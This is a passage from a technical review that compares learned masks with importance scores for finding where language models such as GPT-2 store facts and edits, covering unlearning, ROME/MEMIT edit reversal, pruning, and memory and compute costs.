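Limiting the candidates reduces this problem. Chang and colleagues mask only feed-forward neurons, so the attention weights that a sentence needs stay in place and cannot be selected. They also spare the lowest layer when removing neurons, because removing neurons there damaged the model's memory of all texts. If the mask did not cover A, the keep-few answer would be B or C alone, which would still miss the other copy.

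A keep-few mask also has a lot of freedom to fit a single text. GPT2-XL has 48 layers of 6,400 feed-forward neurons, so Chang and colleagues train 307,200 gates to reproduce a continuation that averages about 150 characters. The neurons left open could produce the text in a way the full model never does, since nearly all the others are partly or fully closed. A remove-few mask leaves most of the model intact, though it can still overfit the prompts in the target set.

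Bayazit and colleagues train a remove-few mask. Their forget loss pushes predictions towards an even spread using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. They also use KL divergence to keep the remaining model's predictions close to the original's on both kinds of retain data, which preserves the original model's behaviour, including its mistakes. They mask only the upper half of the layers, reasoning that lower layers handle basic features of language that the model may need before it can use any fact.

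*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines a remove-few mask with an importance score. The target set consists of statements the model generated that trusted sources do not support. The method scores each neuron by its activation times the gradient with respect to that activation, keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring neurons in each layer, and trains gates only on those. The objective lowers the log-probability of the unsupported words, limits the KL divergence from the original model on other prompts, and adds an L1 penalty. The shortlist makes the search much smaller, but a neuron that the score misses cannot be selected later.

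Of the two forget losses, only the one that targets an even spread over the vocabulary has a minimum, which is zero. The other, the answer's log-probability, has no lower limit, and reducing the probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the loss as much as reducing it from 1 to 0.01. Training with this loss can therefore keep closing gates long after the model has stopped giving the answer, limited only by the other two terms. Zhang and colleagues use the trained gates in the edited model without rounding them. This avoids a mismatch between training and use, but it leaves neurons weakened by different amounts, with no clear division between those that store the target and those that don't.

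## What learned masks have found about facts and edits

Bayazit and colleagues first published their study of remove-few masks in 2023. The study is now dated, as the largest GPT-2 model they used has only 1.5 billion weights. It still matters because they repeated their searches with different random seeds and found masks that suppressed the same facts by removing almost entirely different weights.

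### Suppressing a dozen facts in GPT-2

The main target sets came from WordNet, a database of relations between words. Each of the seven sets had 11 to 19 statements about one concept, such as "A chart is a map", and the model had to supply the last word. Three more sets, with 36 to 40 statements each, came from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense knowledge. The retain set for WordNet combined 9,751 statements about other things with passages from Wikipedia.

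The training loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal L=1.5\,D(U\,\|\,q_T)+D(p_K\,\|\,q_K)+D(p_W\,\|\,q_W)+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i\sigma(\log\alpha_i).$$

$D$ is the KL divergence, $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, $p$ is the original model's predictions, and $q$ is its predictions without the selected weights. The first term suppresses the target facts ($T$), the next two preserve the other facts ($K$) and the Wikipedia text ($W$), and the last is the sparsity penalty, whose coefficient $\lambda$ rises from 2 to 3 in the second half of training. The mask could select from the roughly 42 million weights in the upper half of GPT-2 small's layers.

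As a control, Bayazit and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen weights from each matrix. The table lists the changes in perplexity, averaged over the seven WordNet sets and three seeds, with the original perplexities in the header.

| Removed from GPT-2 small | Target facts (162.4) | Other facts (73.2) | Wikipedia text (37.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask, 1.4% of weights | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
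| Random 1.4% of weights | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Learned mask, 4.7% of neurons | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random 4.7% of neurons | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The weight masks were highly selective, but GPT-2 small predicted these facts poorly even before any weights were removed. Its perplexity of 162 corresponds to a probability of about 0.6% for the right word. Removing the selected weights made that word about a third as likely on average, and its position in the model's ranking of possible words fell from about 45th to 366th. Results also varied widely. The average increase in perplexity was 62 for statements about buildings and 2,217 for those about magnitude, and for one set it ranged from 39 to 1,406 depending on the seed. Bayazit and colleagues also used these same measures to choose which saved version of each mask to report, which makes the learned masks look somewhat better than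 they are.

Larger GPT-2 models gave similar results. Perplexity on three of the target sets rose by an average of 256 in GPT-2 medium, 5,780 in GPT-2 large and 536 in GPT-2 XL, while perplexity on other facts rose by about 3 in each model. One of the six masks for GPT-2 medium did not suppress its target at all.

### What each part of the loss contributes

Bayazit and colleagues retrained the weight masks with one term of the loss left out at a time, using three target sets and two seeds:

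| Term left out | Target facts | Other facts | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +378.1 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Suppression | −7.2 | −3.2 | +0.2 |
| Preserving other facts | +21,141.1 | +1,697.5 | +0.2 |
| Preserving Wikipedia text | +259.8 | +9.0 | +25.9 |

Without the term for other facts, the mask suppressed the target facts far more strongly, but largely by disabling every statement of the form "An A is a B", which the term is meant to prevent. Perplexity on the Wikipedia text hardly changed, so it would not have revealed this damage. Without the sparsity penalty, the search never got beyond its starting size.

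They also trained a keep-few mask, which only had to keep enough weights to express the target facts on their own. It kept 0.2% of the weights. Removing those weights from the full model raised perplexity by 154 on the target facts and by 83.5 on other facts, so they included many weights that other facts also need.

Neuron masks were less selective than weight masks. They damaged other facts more, and ordinary text less, than removing the same number of neurons at random. This fits the concern that neurons take part in too many behaviours for a mask to separate one fact from the rest.

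A test on 20 other phrasings checked whether the weight masks' effect was limited to one wording. For three target sets, perplexity rose by 492, 685 and 916, while perplexity on other facts barely rose or fell. The increases on the target sets were only about 15% to 28% of the average starting perplexity on the new phrasings, which was 3,231, though they were larger in absolute terms than those on the original wording. The effect carried over to other wordings, but GPT-2 small could hardly complete the statements in those wordings even before the weights were removed.

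Finally, Bayazit and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could make up for the missing weights. They matched 363 test questions from CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of five-option questions, to facts in ConceptNet. They trained a mask to suppress those facts, removed the selected weights from GPT-2 small and fine-tuned the remaining model on the benchmark's training questions. The table gives accuracy on the 363 questions, with changes in percentage points.

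| What fine-tuning could change | Full model | After random removal | After removal by the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a new answer layer | 37.2% | −3.2 | −14.4 |
| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 48.7% | −1.8 | −4.0 |
| All weights | 42.8% | +2.4 | −3.6 |

When only the answer layer was trainable, accuracy fell to 22.8%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning the rest of the model as well restored most of the lost accuracy. A mask trained on half of the questions lowered accuracy on that half by an average of 3.6 points more than on the other half across six comparisons, though one comparison showed the opposite. The removal therefore had some effect on the particular facts, but much of the knowledge was either still in the model or easy to relearn.

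### Different seeds, different weights

For three of the WordNet sets, Bayazit and colleagues compared the weight masks from three seeds. They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of weights that all the masks share divided by the number that appear in at least one. The similarity was about 3.7%, far above the roughly 0.005% expected if each mask had picked 1.2% of the weights at random. But masks for three different sets of facts, trained with the same seed, had a similarity of 3.6%, so masks for the same facts were hardly more alike than masks for different facts. The overlap may just reflect the parts of the model that any such mask tends to select, since all the masks were densest in the attention matrices of the first and last layers they covered.

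Combining the three masks gave these changes in perplexity:

| Weights removed | Share of candidates | Target facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mask | 1.2% | +379.1 | +0.7 |
| Weights in any of the three masks | 3.1% | +1,984.4 | +44.9 |
| Weights in at least two | 0.5% | +4.9 | +4.5 |
| Weights in all three | 0.1% | +7.9 | +3.7 |

No small common core accounted for the suppression. Removing all three masks together had a much larger effect, although part of it was general damage. Measured in loss instead of perplexity, removing all three had a little over twice the effect of removing one, so the three effects did not fully add up. These figures may be wrong, because an appendix to the paper prints exactly the same numbers for combining masks of different fact sets, and one of the two tables is probably a copying error.

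One possible explanation is that the model stores each fact redundantly, in several partial copies that each add to the right word's score. Removing any one copy would then lower the word's probability, and removing several would lower it further. Several complete copies of each fact would not fit the results, because no single mask would then have much effect.

The masks might also be disrupting the same computation at different steps. To complete "A chart is a", the model has to process the word "chart", retrieve something about it and turn that into a prediction. Damage at any of these steps could suppress the answer, so the selected weights need not store the fact. The masks are concentrated in attention matrices, which is compatible with this explanation because attention mainly moves information between positions.

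Alternatively, the search may be too loosely constrained to find the same mask each time. It sets 42 million gates to suppress fewer than 20 facts, and many masks could have almost the same loss. Suppose a single store of 1,000 weights adds 10 to the right word's logit margin, 0.01 from each weight, and the search needs to lower the margin by 1. Removing any 100 of those weights would be enough, and two random choices of 100 have a Jaccard similarity of only about 5%. Masks can therefore overlap little even if there is only one store. The mask sizes also suggest that the search was loosely constrained, because for one set of facts, different seeds selected from 0.8% to 3.7% of the weights.

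### Telling the explanations apart

A direct test of a mask is to forbid the weights it selected and search again. If the second mask is much worse, the first found something the model cannot easily do without. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, using masks over the connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They trained one keep-few mask, then another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The masks kept 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and GPT-2 solved the task perfectly with either one. They shared 96 connections, a Jaccard similarity of 4.1%, about twice what random sets of those sizes would have.

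Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several working mechanisms for the task at the same time, but their removal test makes this less clear. Removing either mask's connections from the full model lowered its accuracy to about 46%, roughly chance. If the second mask had found an independent mechanism that works in the normal model, that mechanism should have kept producing the right name after the first was removed. Either the 96 connections the masks share matter a great deal, or the second set works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

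There is some evidence that shared connections are important. Across 20 searches with the penalty, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one mask, but only 11 appeared in every mask. Those 11 alone solved more than 90% of the examples. Chen and colleagues then reduced them to three, which solved 86.7%. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. When they excluded all three from the search, no mask did well on the whole task, though masks for each of its two sentence patterns still did. Masks that overlap very little can therefore still share a few important connections, though the combined masks of Bayazit and colleagues did not.

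The choice of loss also affects how much seeds agree. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, the two least similar masks had a Jaccard similarity of 6% when the loss scored only the right answer, and 34% when it scored how well the masked model matched the full model's probabilities for all words. At least some of the variation therefore comes from how weakly the loss constrains the mask. Averaging can reduce the variation further. *Certified Circuits* (2026), a study of image classifiers, reports similarities above 95% between seeds for a procedure based on 1,000 random deletions, and calls its results stable for this reason. But a stable procedure could still pick the same answer every time when several are equally good.

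If there are few enough candidates, one can test every subset instead of searching. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this for groups of 12 neurons in three models with one to two billion weights. The questions had two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from a question about the first step alone often changed the model's preferred answer from "Scar" to "Simba". In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. The neurons' effects roughly added up, much as in the example of the 1,000 weights, so any subset with a large enough combined effect was sufficient. Separate subsets were more common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer, although Yavuz chose the cut-off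 for that comparison after seeing some of the data.

Yavuz also found that setting neurons to zero can make them appear to store a specific fact when they don't. In a separate test on questions about capital cities, zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that all the questions relied on, with no sign of information about any particular city. Training a mask to retain other facts of the same form, as Bayazit and colleagues did, offers some protection against selecting such neurons, but training it on the target alone offers none.

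### Masks in models with up to 27 billion weights

Elhelo and colleagues adapted Bayazit and colleagues' method to four newer models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Each mask covered neurons and attention heads and targeted one fact in one question format, such as multiple choice. The loss trained each mask to select a set that was necessary for the answer and, in the test with placeholder tokens, sufficient to recover it. It also penalised effects on other facts in the same format and on the same fact in other formats.

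In tests on countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing the selected components lowered accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, and lowered accuracy on everything else by at most 8%. Copying their activations into the damaged prompt recovered at least 69% of the lost accuracy. In the 27-billion-weight model, accuracy on the target fell by 10% to 93%, and other accuracies changed by at most 2%. None of the wordings in these tests were used to train the masks.

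The neurons selected for one fact in different formats had a Jaccard similarity of about 5%, compared with 0.4% for random sets from the same layers. Elhelo and colleagues take this as evidence that models store a fact separately for each format. But they did not compare several masks for the same fact in the same format, so the earlier result on seeds makes the overlap hard to interpret. If those masks also had a similarity of only 5%, the low overlap between formats would not be evidence of separate storage.

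The selective damage is better evidence. Elhelo and colleagues argue that breaking a store shared between formats should harm a fact in all of them, and that breaking the components that handle one format should harm all facts in that format. Neither happened. But the masks were trained to be selective in this way, so the result shows that such sets of components exist, not that the model has only one per fact and format. They suggest excluding the components already found and searching again within one format, which would help show whether there are other sets.

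A model may also have more than one way to retrieve a fact. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the components for questions about landmarks reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Removing the components for a different format hurt answers with reasoning more than direct ones. Reasoning apparently lets the model draw on what it can retrieve in other formats.

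### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, used masks to study what happens to an old fact when someone edits a model. They looked at two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT. ROME changes the outgoing weights $W$ of one feed-forward layer. If $k$ is the vector of neuron activations at the subject's name, the layer normally outputs $Wk$. ROME finds an output $v^*$ that would lead the model to the new answer, and then changes the weights to

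$$\hat W=W+u\,w^\top,\qquad u=\frac{v^*-Wk}{w^\top k},$$

so that $\hat Wk=v^*$. It chooses $w$ to disturb the outputs for other subjects as little as possible. MEMIT spreads its changes over several neighbouring layers and can make many edits at once.

Holmov and colleagues made 3,000 separate ROME edits, each replacing a true answer with a false one. For example, an edit might make the model complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium". Each edit produces a different matrix $\hat W_i$, but they trained a single mask $K$ for all the edits, running the model with $\hat W_i\odot K$ for edit $i$. The loss pushed the mask to make the old answer clearly more likely than the new one, remove at most about 10% of the weights, and keep predictions close to those of the unedited model. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once and masked only one of the edited layers.

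An edit counts as reversed if the model again ranks the old answer above the new one. The figures below are for edits not used to train the mask, and perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text.

| Method and model | Layer's weights removed | Edits reversed | Original top prediction restored | Perplexity: original, edited, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% | 17.8, 44.5, 25.7 |
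| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% | 9.5, 9.6, 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% | 7.4, 8.1, 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% | 17.8, 17.9, 19.0 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% | 9.5, 10.8, 12.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% | 7.4, 7.7, 7.7 |

The ROME masks also reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2 for ten kinds of fact that were absent from training. The masks cannot have memorised the answers to these facts, so the old answers must come from the model. When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask active while ROME made new edits, the success rate of those edits fell from 98% to 38%.

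### Whether edits overwrite or suppress

Holmov and colleagues infer that ROME and MEMIT leave the old fact in place and suppress it. They split the new answer's score into contributions from each layer. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised the edited layer's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55, and attention in later layers then contributed far more than usual. The mask removed most of this extra contribution from attention. Later feed-forward layers behaved similarly for old and new answers, which they take as a sign that the model still processes the old fact. They think this also explains why edits often fail to carry over to related facts.

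The old fact plausibly survives somewhere in the edited model. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) gives evidence for this by recovering old answers from models edited with MEMIT, changing only the prompt and leaving the edited weights alone. But survival somewhere in the model is a modest claim for ROME, which changes only one of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. That layer could have lost its contribution to the old fact while other layers kept theirs, in which case the edit would have overwritten one part of the stored fact and outweighed the rest.

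The mask sets weights to zero instead of restoring their values from before the edit, and it mostly covers weights that ROME hardly changed. In GPT-2 XL, the edits' changes to the whole matrix had an average norm (overall size) of 18.5, while the changes at the masked positions had a norm of 1.85. For a random 10% of positions, the norm would have been about 5.8. Much of the reversal may therefore come from removing original weights that help pass on the edit's signal.

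In the blocking experiment, ROME still succeeded in 38% of cases, so the masked weights are not strictly necessary for an edit. Holmov and colleagues compared their mask with simpler pruning rules but report no comparison with random masks of the same size. Removing a random 10% of the layer might also make editing harder, so without that control we can't tell how much of the drop in ROME's success is due to these particular weights. They also don't compare masks from different seeds, but given the results in GPT-2, a different 10% would probably work too.

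Some of the strong signal may also come from the version of ROME used. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that flaws in the original implementation caused models to collapse after repeated edits, and that a corrected version makes changes about ten times smaller. Holmov and colleagues saw single edits raise GPT-2 XL's perplexity into the hundreds and, in one case, to nearly 22 million. If they used the flawed version, the unusually strong attention in that model could partly result from oversized edits. The flaw is unlikely to explain all of it, because MEMIT showed the same pattern with smaller changes per layer and barely affected GPT-2 XL's perplexity.

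## Why the two approaches choose different weights, and what each costs

A diagonal importance score, such as Optimal Brain Damage's, estimates the effect of each weight alone, while mask training takes into account the joint effect of many weights. The two methods can therefore choose different weights even when both work as intended, as two small examples show.

### Weights that add up

Suppose the loss on "Dublin" depends on the sum of two weights:

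$$L=\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-2)^2,\qquad w_1=w_2=1.$$

The loss and its gradient are zero here, and every entry of the Hessian is 1. Each weight has a diagonal score of 0.5, which is exactly how much the loss rises when only that weight is set to zero. The two scores sum to 1, but removing both weights raises the loss to 2 because the scores omit the cross term $H_{12}w_1w_2$, which equals 1.

Leaving out the cross term can lead to the wrong selection. Suppose we add a third weight with its own loss term, $0.8(1-w_3)^2$, and can select two weights. Selecting by the diagonal scores gives the third weight and one of the pair. Removing these two raises the loss by 1.3, while removing the pair would raise it by 2. Mask training can select the pair because, with all three gates at 0.9, closing either of the pair's gates further raises the loss at a rate of 0.2, compared with 0.16 for the third gate.

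Optimal Brain Surgeon ranks the pair even lower. If $w_1$ goes to zero, $w_2$ can rise to 2 and the loss stays at zero, so neither weight seems to matter. (The Hessian has no inverse here. Adding 0.01 to its diagonal, a common fix, gives each weight a score of about 0.01.) A version of the formula that scores whole sets gives the pair about 2, because no other weight is left to compensate. *The LLM Surgeon* (van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) includes this version in a pruning method that uses K-FAC on models with up to seven billion weights. But even there, the method scores each candidate separately when choosing what to remove.

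### Weights that back each other up

Now suppose that either weight is enough on its own. With a gate on each weight, let the strength of recall be

$$f=1-(1-m_1)(1-m_2).$$

Closing either gate alone leaves $f$ at 1, but closing both takes it to 0. At $(1,1)$, the first and second derivatives with respect to each gate are zero, so both diagonal scores are zero. The cross derivative is $-1$. Closing both gates changes each gate's value by $-1$, so the cross term predicts that $f$ changes by $-1 \cdot (-1)(-1) = -1$. This prediction is exact because $f$ has no terms above second order.

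Fisher information can't replace the Hessian here. It averages products of gradients, and both gradients are zero at $(1,1)$, so even the full Fisher matrix contains only zeros. K-FAC approximates that matrix, so it doesn't help either. Measuring the effect of zeroing each weight alone also gives zero for both.

A mask that starts at $(1,1)$ gets no gradient from $f$. At $(0.5,0.5)$ the slope is 0.5 for each gate, so training can close both. Suppose a remove-few mask minimises $f$ plus a penalty of 0.2 for each closed gate. Closing both gates lowers the total from 1 to 0.4, so the best mask selects both weights. But the slope of this total for the first gate is $(1-m_2)-0.2$, and training moves the gate towards closed only when that slope is positive, which requires $m_2$ below 0.8. Both gates therefore close if they start at 0.5, but if they start at 0.9 they drift to 1 and the mask selects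 nothing.

Random gates have the same problem. If they open independently, average recall follows the same formula, with each gate's probability of being open in place of $m$. When two gates both start with a probability of 0.99, the slope of average recall with respect to either probability is only 0.01.

The starting values can also decide which copy a keep-few mask selects. With the same penalty of 0.2 for each open gate, a mask that starts at $(0.5,0.6)$ ends with only the second gate open, and one that starts at $(0.6,0.5)$ ends with only the first open. This may explain some of the differences between masks trained with different random seeds.

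### Evidence of backups in GPT-2

*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) described separate sets of neurons that store the same fact, which the model can recall only if at least one set is active. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, looked for larger sets of this kind in GPT-2. They started with neurons that an existing method had linked to a fact, grouped the strongly connected ones, and kept the groups that, when active, gave the right answer a high probability. They then suppressed every combination of groups.

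Suppressing only some of a fact's groups lowered the answer's probability by 9.3% on average, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.6%. If the groups' effects had added up, suppressing some of them would have lowered it by about 28% on average, half the full effect. Suppressing both neurons in the pairs that the 2023 method found lowered the probability by only 0.9%.

The larger groups behave like backups, but contributions that add up can look the same when the measure is a probability. Suppose the right answer has a logit margin of 6 and each of two groups contributes 4. Removing one group lowers the margin to 2 and the probability by 12%. Removing both lowers the margin to $-2$ and the probability by 88%. Measuring the change in the margin would distinguish additive contributions from true backups. The search could also have missed neurons with a perfect backup, because it began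 with neurons that already had high scores.

### Measuring interactions without a mask

With a few hundred candidates, every cross term can be estimated. *CoCurve* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this for pruning, with attention heads and groups of feed-forward neurons as the candidates. It measures damage by the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the pruned model's. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the original model, so the curvature term is the first in the Taylor expansion that can be nonzero.

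Their procedure removes each unit alone, records how the logits change, and compares these changes across units. The cross term for two units is positive if their removals shift the logits in the same direction, and negative if the shifts partly cancel. A positive term means that removing both units does more damage than their separate scores suggest. An eight-billion-weight Llama model has 768 such units, so the procedure needs 768 ablations, compared with 294,528 to test every pair.

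The method then removes units one at a time. For a candidate $u$ and a set $S$ of units already removed, the estimated additional damage is

$$\tfrac12H_{uu}+\lambda\sum_{v\in S}H_{uv}.$$

Here $\lambda$ controls how much the cross terms count, and Gong and colleagues choose the value that causes the least damage on held-out text. Each step removes the unit with the lowest score relative to its size. Localisation would instead select the unit with the highest score relative to its size.

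To isolate the benefit of the cross terms, the researchers kept the split between attention and feed-forward units fixed and changed only which units they chose within each type. Including the cross terms lowered perplexity by 0.4 when they pruned 20% of the model and by 8.2 when they pruned 30%. In the Llama model, 87 units had low individual scores but interacted strongly with others. Across five models, the researchers compared removing units of this kind with removing weakly interacting units matched in score, type and size. Removing the strongly interacting units did more damage in 19 of 20 groups of tasks, by up to 23.7 percentage points.

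This is good evidence that separate scores miss important interactions, but the method would still miss a perfect backup pair, because removing either unit alone leaves the logits unchanged and the estimated cross term is therefore zero. Adding units one at a time can also go wrong, even when the cross terms are exact. In the three-weight example, it would choose the third weight first, because its score is 0.8, and then have room for only one of the pair.

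Some of the apparent benefit of modelling interactions in pruning comes from repairing the model afterwards. When van der Ouderaa and colleagues removed half of Llama-2-7B by deleting rows and columns of its matrices, perplexity rose from 5.12 to 46.64 with independent scores and no repair. It rose to 25.62 when they adjusted the remaining weights using correlations within each row or column, and to 15.38 when they also used correlations between them. The last two versions still scored each row and column separately, so the drop from 25.62 to 15.38 came from better repair, which ablation does not include.

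### How the assumptions differ

A Taylor estimate becomes unreliable for large changes, so van der Ouderaa and colleagues prune in up to 40 steps and estimate the curvature again after each. In one comparison, they removed the 20% of individual weights with the lowest K-FAC scores in a single step. Perplexity hardly changed in three models, but in OPT-2.7B it rose from 12.47 to 130,220. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it only to 13.18. Mask training doesn't have to extrapolate to large changes, because it runs the model with weights fully or partly removed.

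The weights that each method chooses depend on the examples used. According to *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), earlier work suggests that different questions about the same fact may activate different knowledge neurons. A score computed on "The capital of Ireland is" may therefore miss weights that matter for "Dublin is the capital of". Averaging over several wordings helps, but a weight that matters for only one wording then gets a lower score.

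Learned masks are more likely than importance scores to overfit to the prompts, but choosing the top 1% of billions of noisy scores also favours weights that score highly by chance.

*MaskPro* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a pruning mask trained on a single text did almost as well as one trained on 320,000, averaging 49.2% accuracy on seven tasks compared with 49.6%. This is weak evidence that localisation would also work with so little text. Training started from a mask that another method had made using 128 texts, which already scored 48.0%. The aim was also to preserve general language ability, whereas a mask for one fact has to separate that fact from thousands of similar ones.

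A diagonal score needs few settings, mainly a way to combine examples, a rule for comparing the target set with the retain set, and how many weights to select. Curvature methods also need a constant to stabilise the inverse. A mask needs a penalty or target size, a learning rate, starting values, a number of training steps and a final threshold. Masks with random gates also need a temperature. Results can be very sensitive to such settings. In Sun and colleagues' method, which uses a running average of recent results to steady training, changing the average's smoothing coefficient from 0.99 to 0.7 lowered average accuracy from 49.6% to 34.3%.

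With the same model and examples, a score that uses the recorded answers gives nearly the same ranking every time, while masks can vary widely between seeds. But a repeatable ranking can still be wrong, since a diagonal score will miss the backup pair on every run. Variation between masks can be useful because it may reveal alternative sets of weights that can't be seen in a single ranking.

### Where a mask starts

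The backup example is a reason to start the gates well below 1, but doing this to every weight in a language model would destroy the model. Sun and colleagues' experiments show that a model tolerates little random change. Their masks keep two of every four consecutive weights. Each training step draws a random variation of the current mask, and training makes the variations that lower the loss more likely.

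When each draw changed about 0.7% of the groups of four, more than 90% of the resulting masks performed extremely badly. Training worked well only when each draw changed about 0.04% of the groups or fewer. The 0.7% and 0.04% figures follow from the researchers' formula for the chance that a group stays the same.

The initial mask affected accuracy more than the training did. Training raised average accuracy from 48.0% to 49.6% when it started from a mask made by SparseGPT, a method that scores weights by their effect on one layer's output. When training started from a random mask, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 36.4% after 20,000 steps and to 42.4% after 70,000. Sun and colleagues estimate that training from a random mask would need at least 300,000 steps.

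A remove-few mask has an easier starting point, because the full model already works and only a few weights need to be removed. But a backup pair produces no gradient at that starting point. One possible compromise is to partly close the gates in one layer or a small group of candidates and leave the rest open.

### Memory

A model with seven billion weights takes up 14 GB at two bytes per weight. The table lists the extra memory needed for scores or masks, assuming four bytes per number. A mask needs four numbers per gate: the gate's trainable value, its gradient and Adam's two running averages.

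| Extra numbers stored | Count | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One score per weight | 7 billion | 28 GB |
| Separate scores for the target and retain sets | 14 billion | 56 GB |
| Mask over all weights | 28 billion | 112 GB |
| Full Hessian | $4.9\times10^{19}$ | 196 billion GB |
| Mask over the feed-forward weights of one Llama-2-7B layer | 541 million | 2.2 GB |
| Mask over all feed-forward neurons of Llama-2-7B | 1.4 million | 5.6 MB |

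These figures leave out the activations that both methods must hold in memory to compute gradients. Computing the scores can take less memory than the table shows, because a program can process one layer at a time and save only the highest scores. Mask training has to keep all its numbers in memory from one step to the next.

K-FAC takes more memory than a diagonal score. For a feed-forward matrix of 4,096 by 11,008, which has 45 million weights, a diagonal score takes 180 MB. K-FAC's two factors contain $4096^2+11008^2$, or about 138 million, numbers and take 552 MB. K-FAC also has to invert both factors, and inverting the larger one takes on the order of a trillion multiplications.

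Sun and colleagues measured memory use for several pruning methods on LLaMA-2-7B. Each method kept two of every four weights without changing their values. The unpruned model has a perplexity of 8.71 on Wikipedia text.

| Method | Basis for the selection | Memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Weight size | 12.8 GB | 307.4 |
| Wanda | Weight size and layer inputs | 21.3 GB | 23.4 |
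| GBLM-Pruner | Gradients as well | 26.9 GB | 21.6 |
| SparseGPT | Effect on one layer's output | 22.2 GB | 21.1 |
| MaskPro | Mask trained without gradients through the model | 35.9 GB | 17.2 |
| MaskLLM | Mask trained with gradients through the model | 331.2 GB | 12.6 |

Masks gave better results here, and the best one, MaskLLM, needed by far the most memory. It uses more than an ordinary mask because it stores a number for each of the six ways to keep two weights out of four, or 1.5 numbers per weight. By the arithmetic above, these numbers with their gradients and running averages take up 168 GB, about half of the measured total. There are 70 ways to keep four weights out of eight, and with that pattern MaskLLM no longer fit into the 640 GB of eight large graphics processors.

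### Computing time

The difference in time can be larger still. MaskLLM used over 1,200 hours of processor time and 520,000 training texts, while the scoring methods used 128 texts. MaskPro takes about 2.7 seconds per step on a model of this size, so its usual 10,000 steps take about 7.5 hours on one processor. Drawing random masks accounts for 86% of that time.

The compute needed for localisation also depends on the number of facts. Suppose there are 1,000 facts to locate, with ten prompts each, and a retain set of 10,000 examples. Squared-gradient scores need 20,000 gradient computations: 10,000 for the target prompts and 10,000 for the retain set, whose scores can be reused for every fact. Learned masks need a separate training run for each fact. If each run has 2,000 steps with 20 examples per step, the total is 40 million gradient computations, 2,000 times as many. Training one mask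 for a whole group of facts takes far less time, but the mask no longer shows which weights belong to which fact.

### Combining scores and masks

The simplest way to reduce the memory and computation a mask needs is to give it fewer candidates. Gates on neurons need almost no memory, but they can't distinguish between weights within a neuron. A mask over one layer's feed-forward weights needs 2.2 GB, but another test must first identify the layer. If the mask covers only upper layers, the gradient computation can also stop at the lowest of them.

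A score can narrow the choice further. Keeping the top 1% of seven billion weights leaves 70 million gates, which need about 1.1 GB of memory plus a list of their positions. In their survey of interpretability methods, Zhang and colleagues also recommend using gradient scores before direct interventions, because a high score doesn't prove that the model needs a component. But a diagonal score would leave a backup pair off the shortlist. Recomputing the scores after slightly shrinking some candidates would help, because with both gates of the backup pair at 0.9, each has a slope of 0.1 instead of zero.

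Using scores to choose the mask's starting values is less restrictive, because every weight remains a candidate. In the three-weight example, the diagonal scores would start the mask with the third weight and one member of the pair removed. Removing the other member would then add 1.5 to the loss, while restoring the third weight would subtract only 0.8, so training is pushed toward swapping them, which gives the right pair. There is no such push in the backup example, because both scores are zero and both gates would start open.

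## Tests of whether the right weights were found

When an importance score and a learned mask select different weights, finding out which is right requires testing them on a model in which someone has fixed the location of the knowledge beforehand. Chang and colleagues built such a test for single sentences in 2023. In July 2026, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues released LACUNA, a test of the same kind for the personal data of invented people.

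### Why methods can't check each other

Two methods may agree only because they do nearly the same calculation. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, prove a link of this kind for a mask method of their own. Each component of the model gets a trainable score $s_i$. Every training step draws a random set size $k$ and sets the gates to

$$m_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k),$$

where $c_k$ is the constant that makes the gates add up to $k$. One training run therefore ranks the components for all set sizes, without a sparsity penalty. A component whose gate is partly closed takes the rest of its activation from a contrasting prompt. The first gradient for the scores is a centred version of the first-order importance score. After one step of plain gradient descent, the scores are on average a version of integrated gradients, the method Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons.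 If a barely trained mask of this kind picks the same neurons as integrated gradients, the agreement follows from the algebra and confirms nothing.

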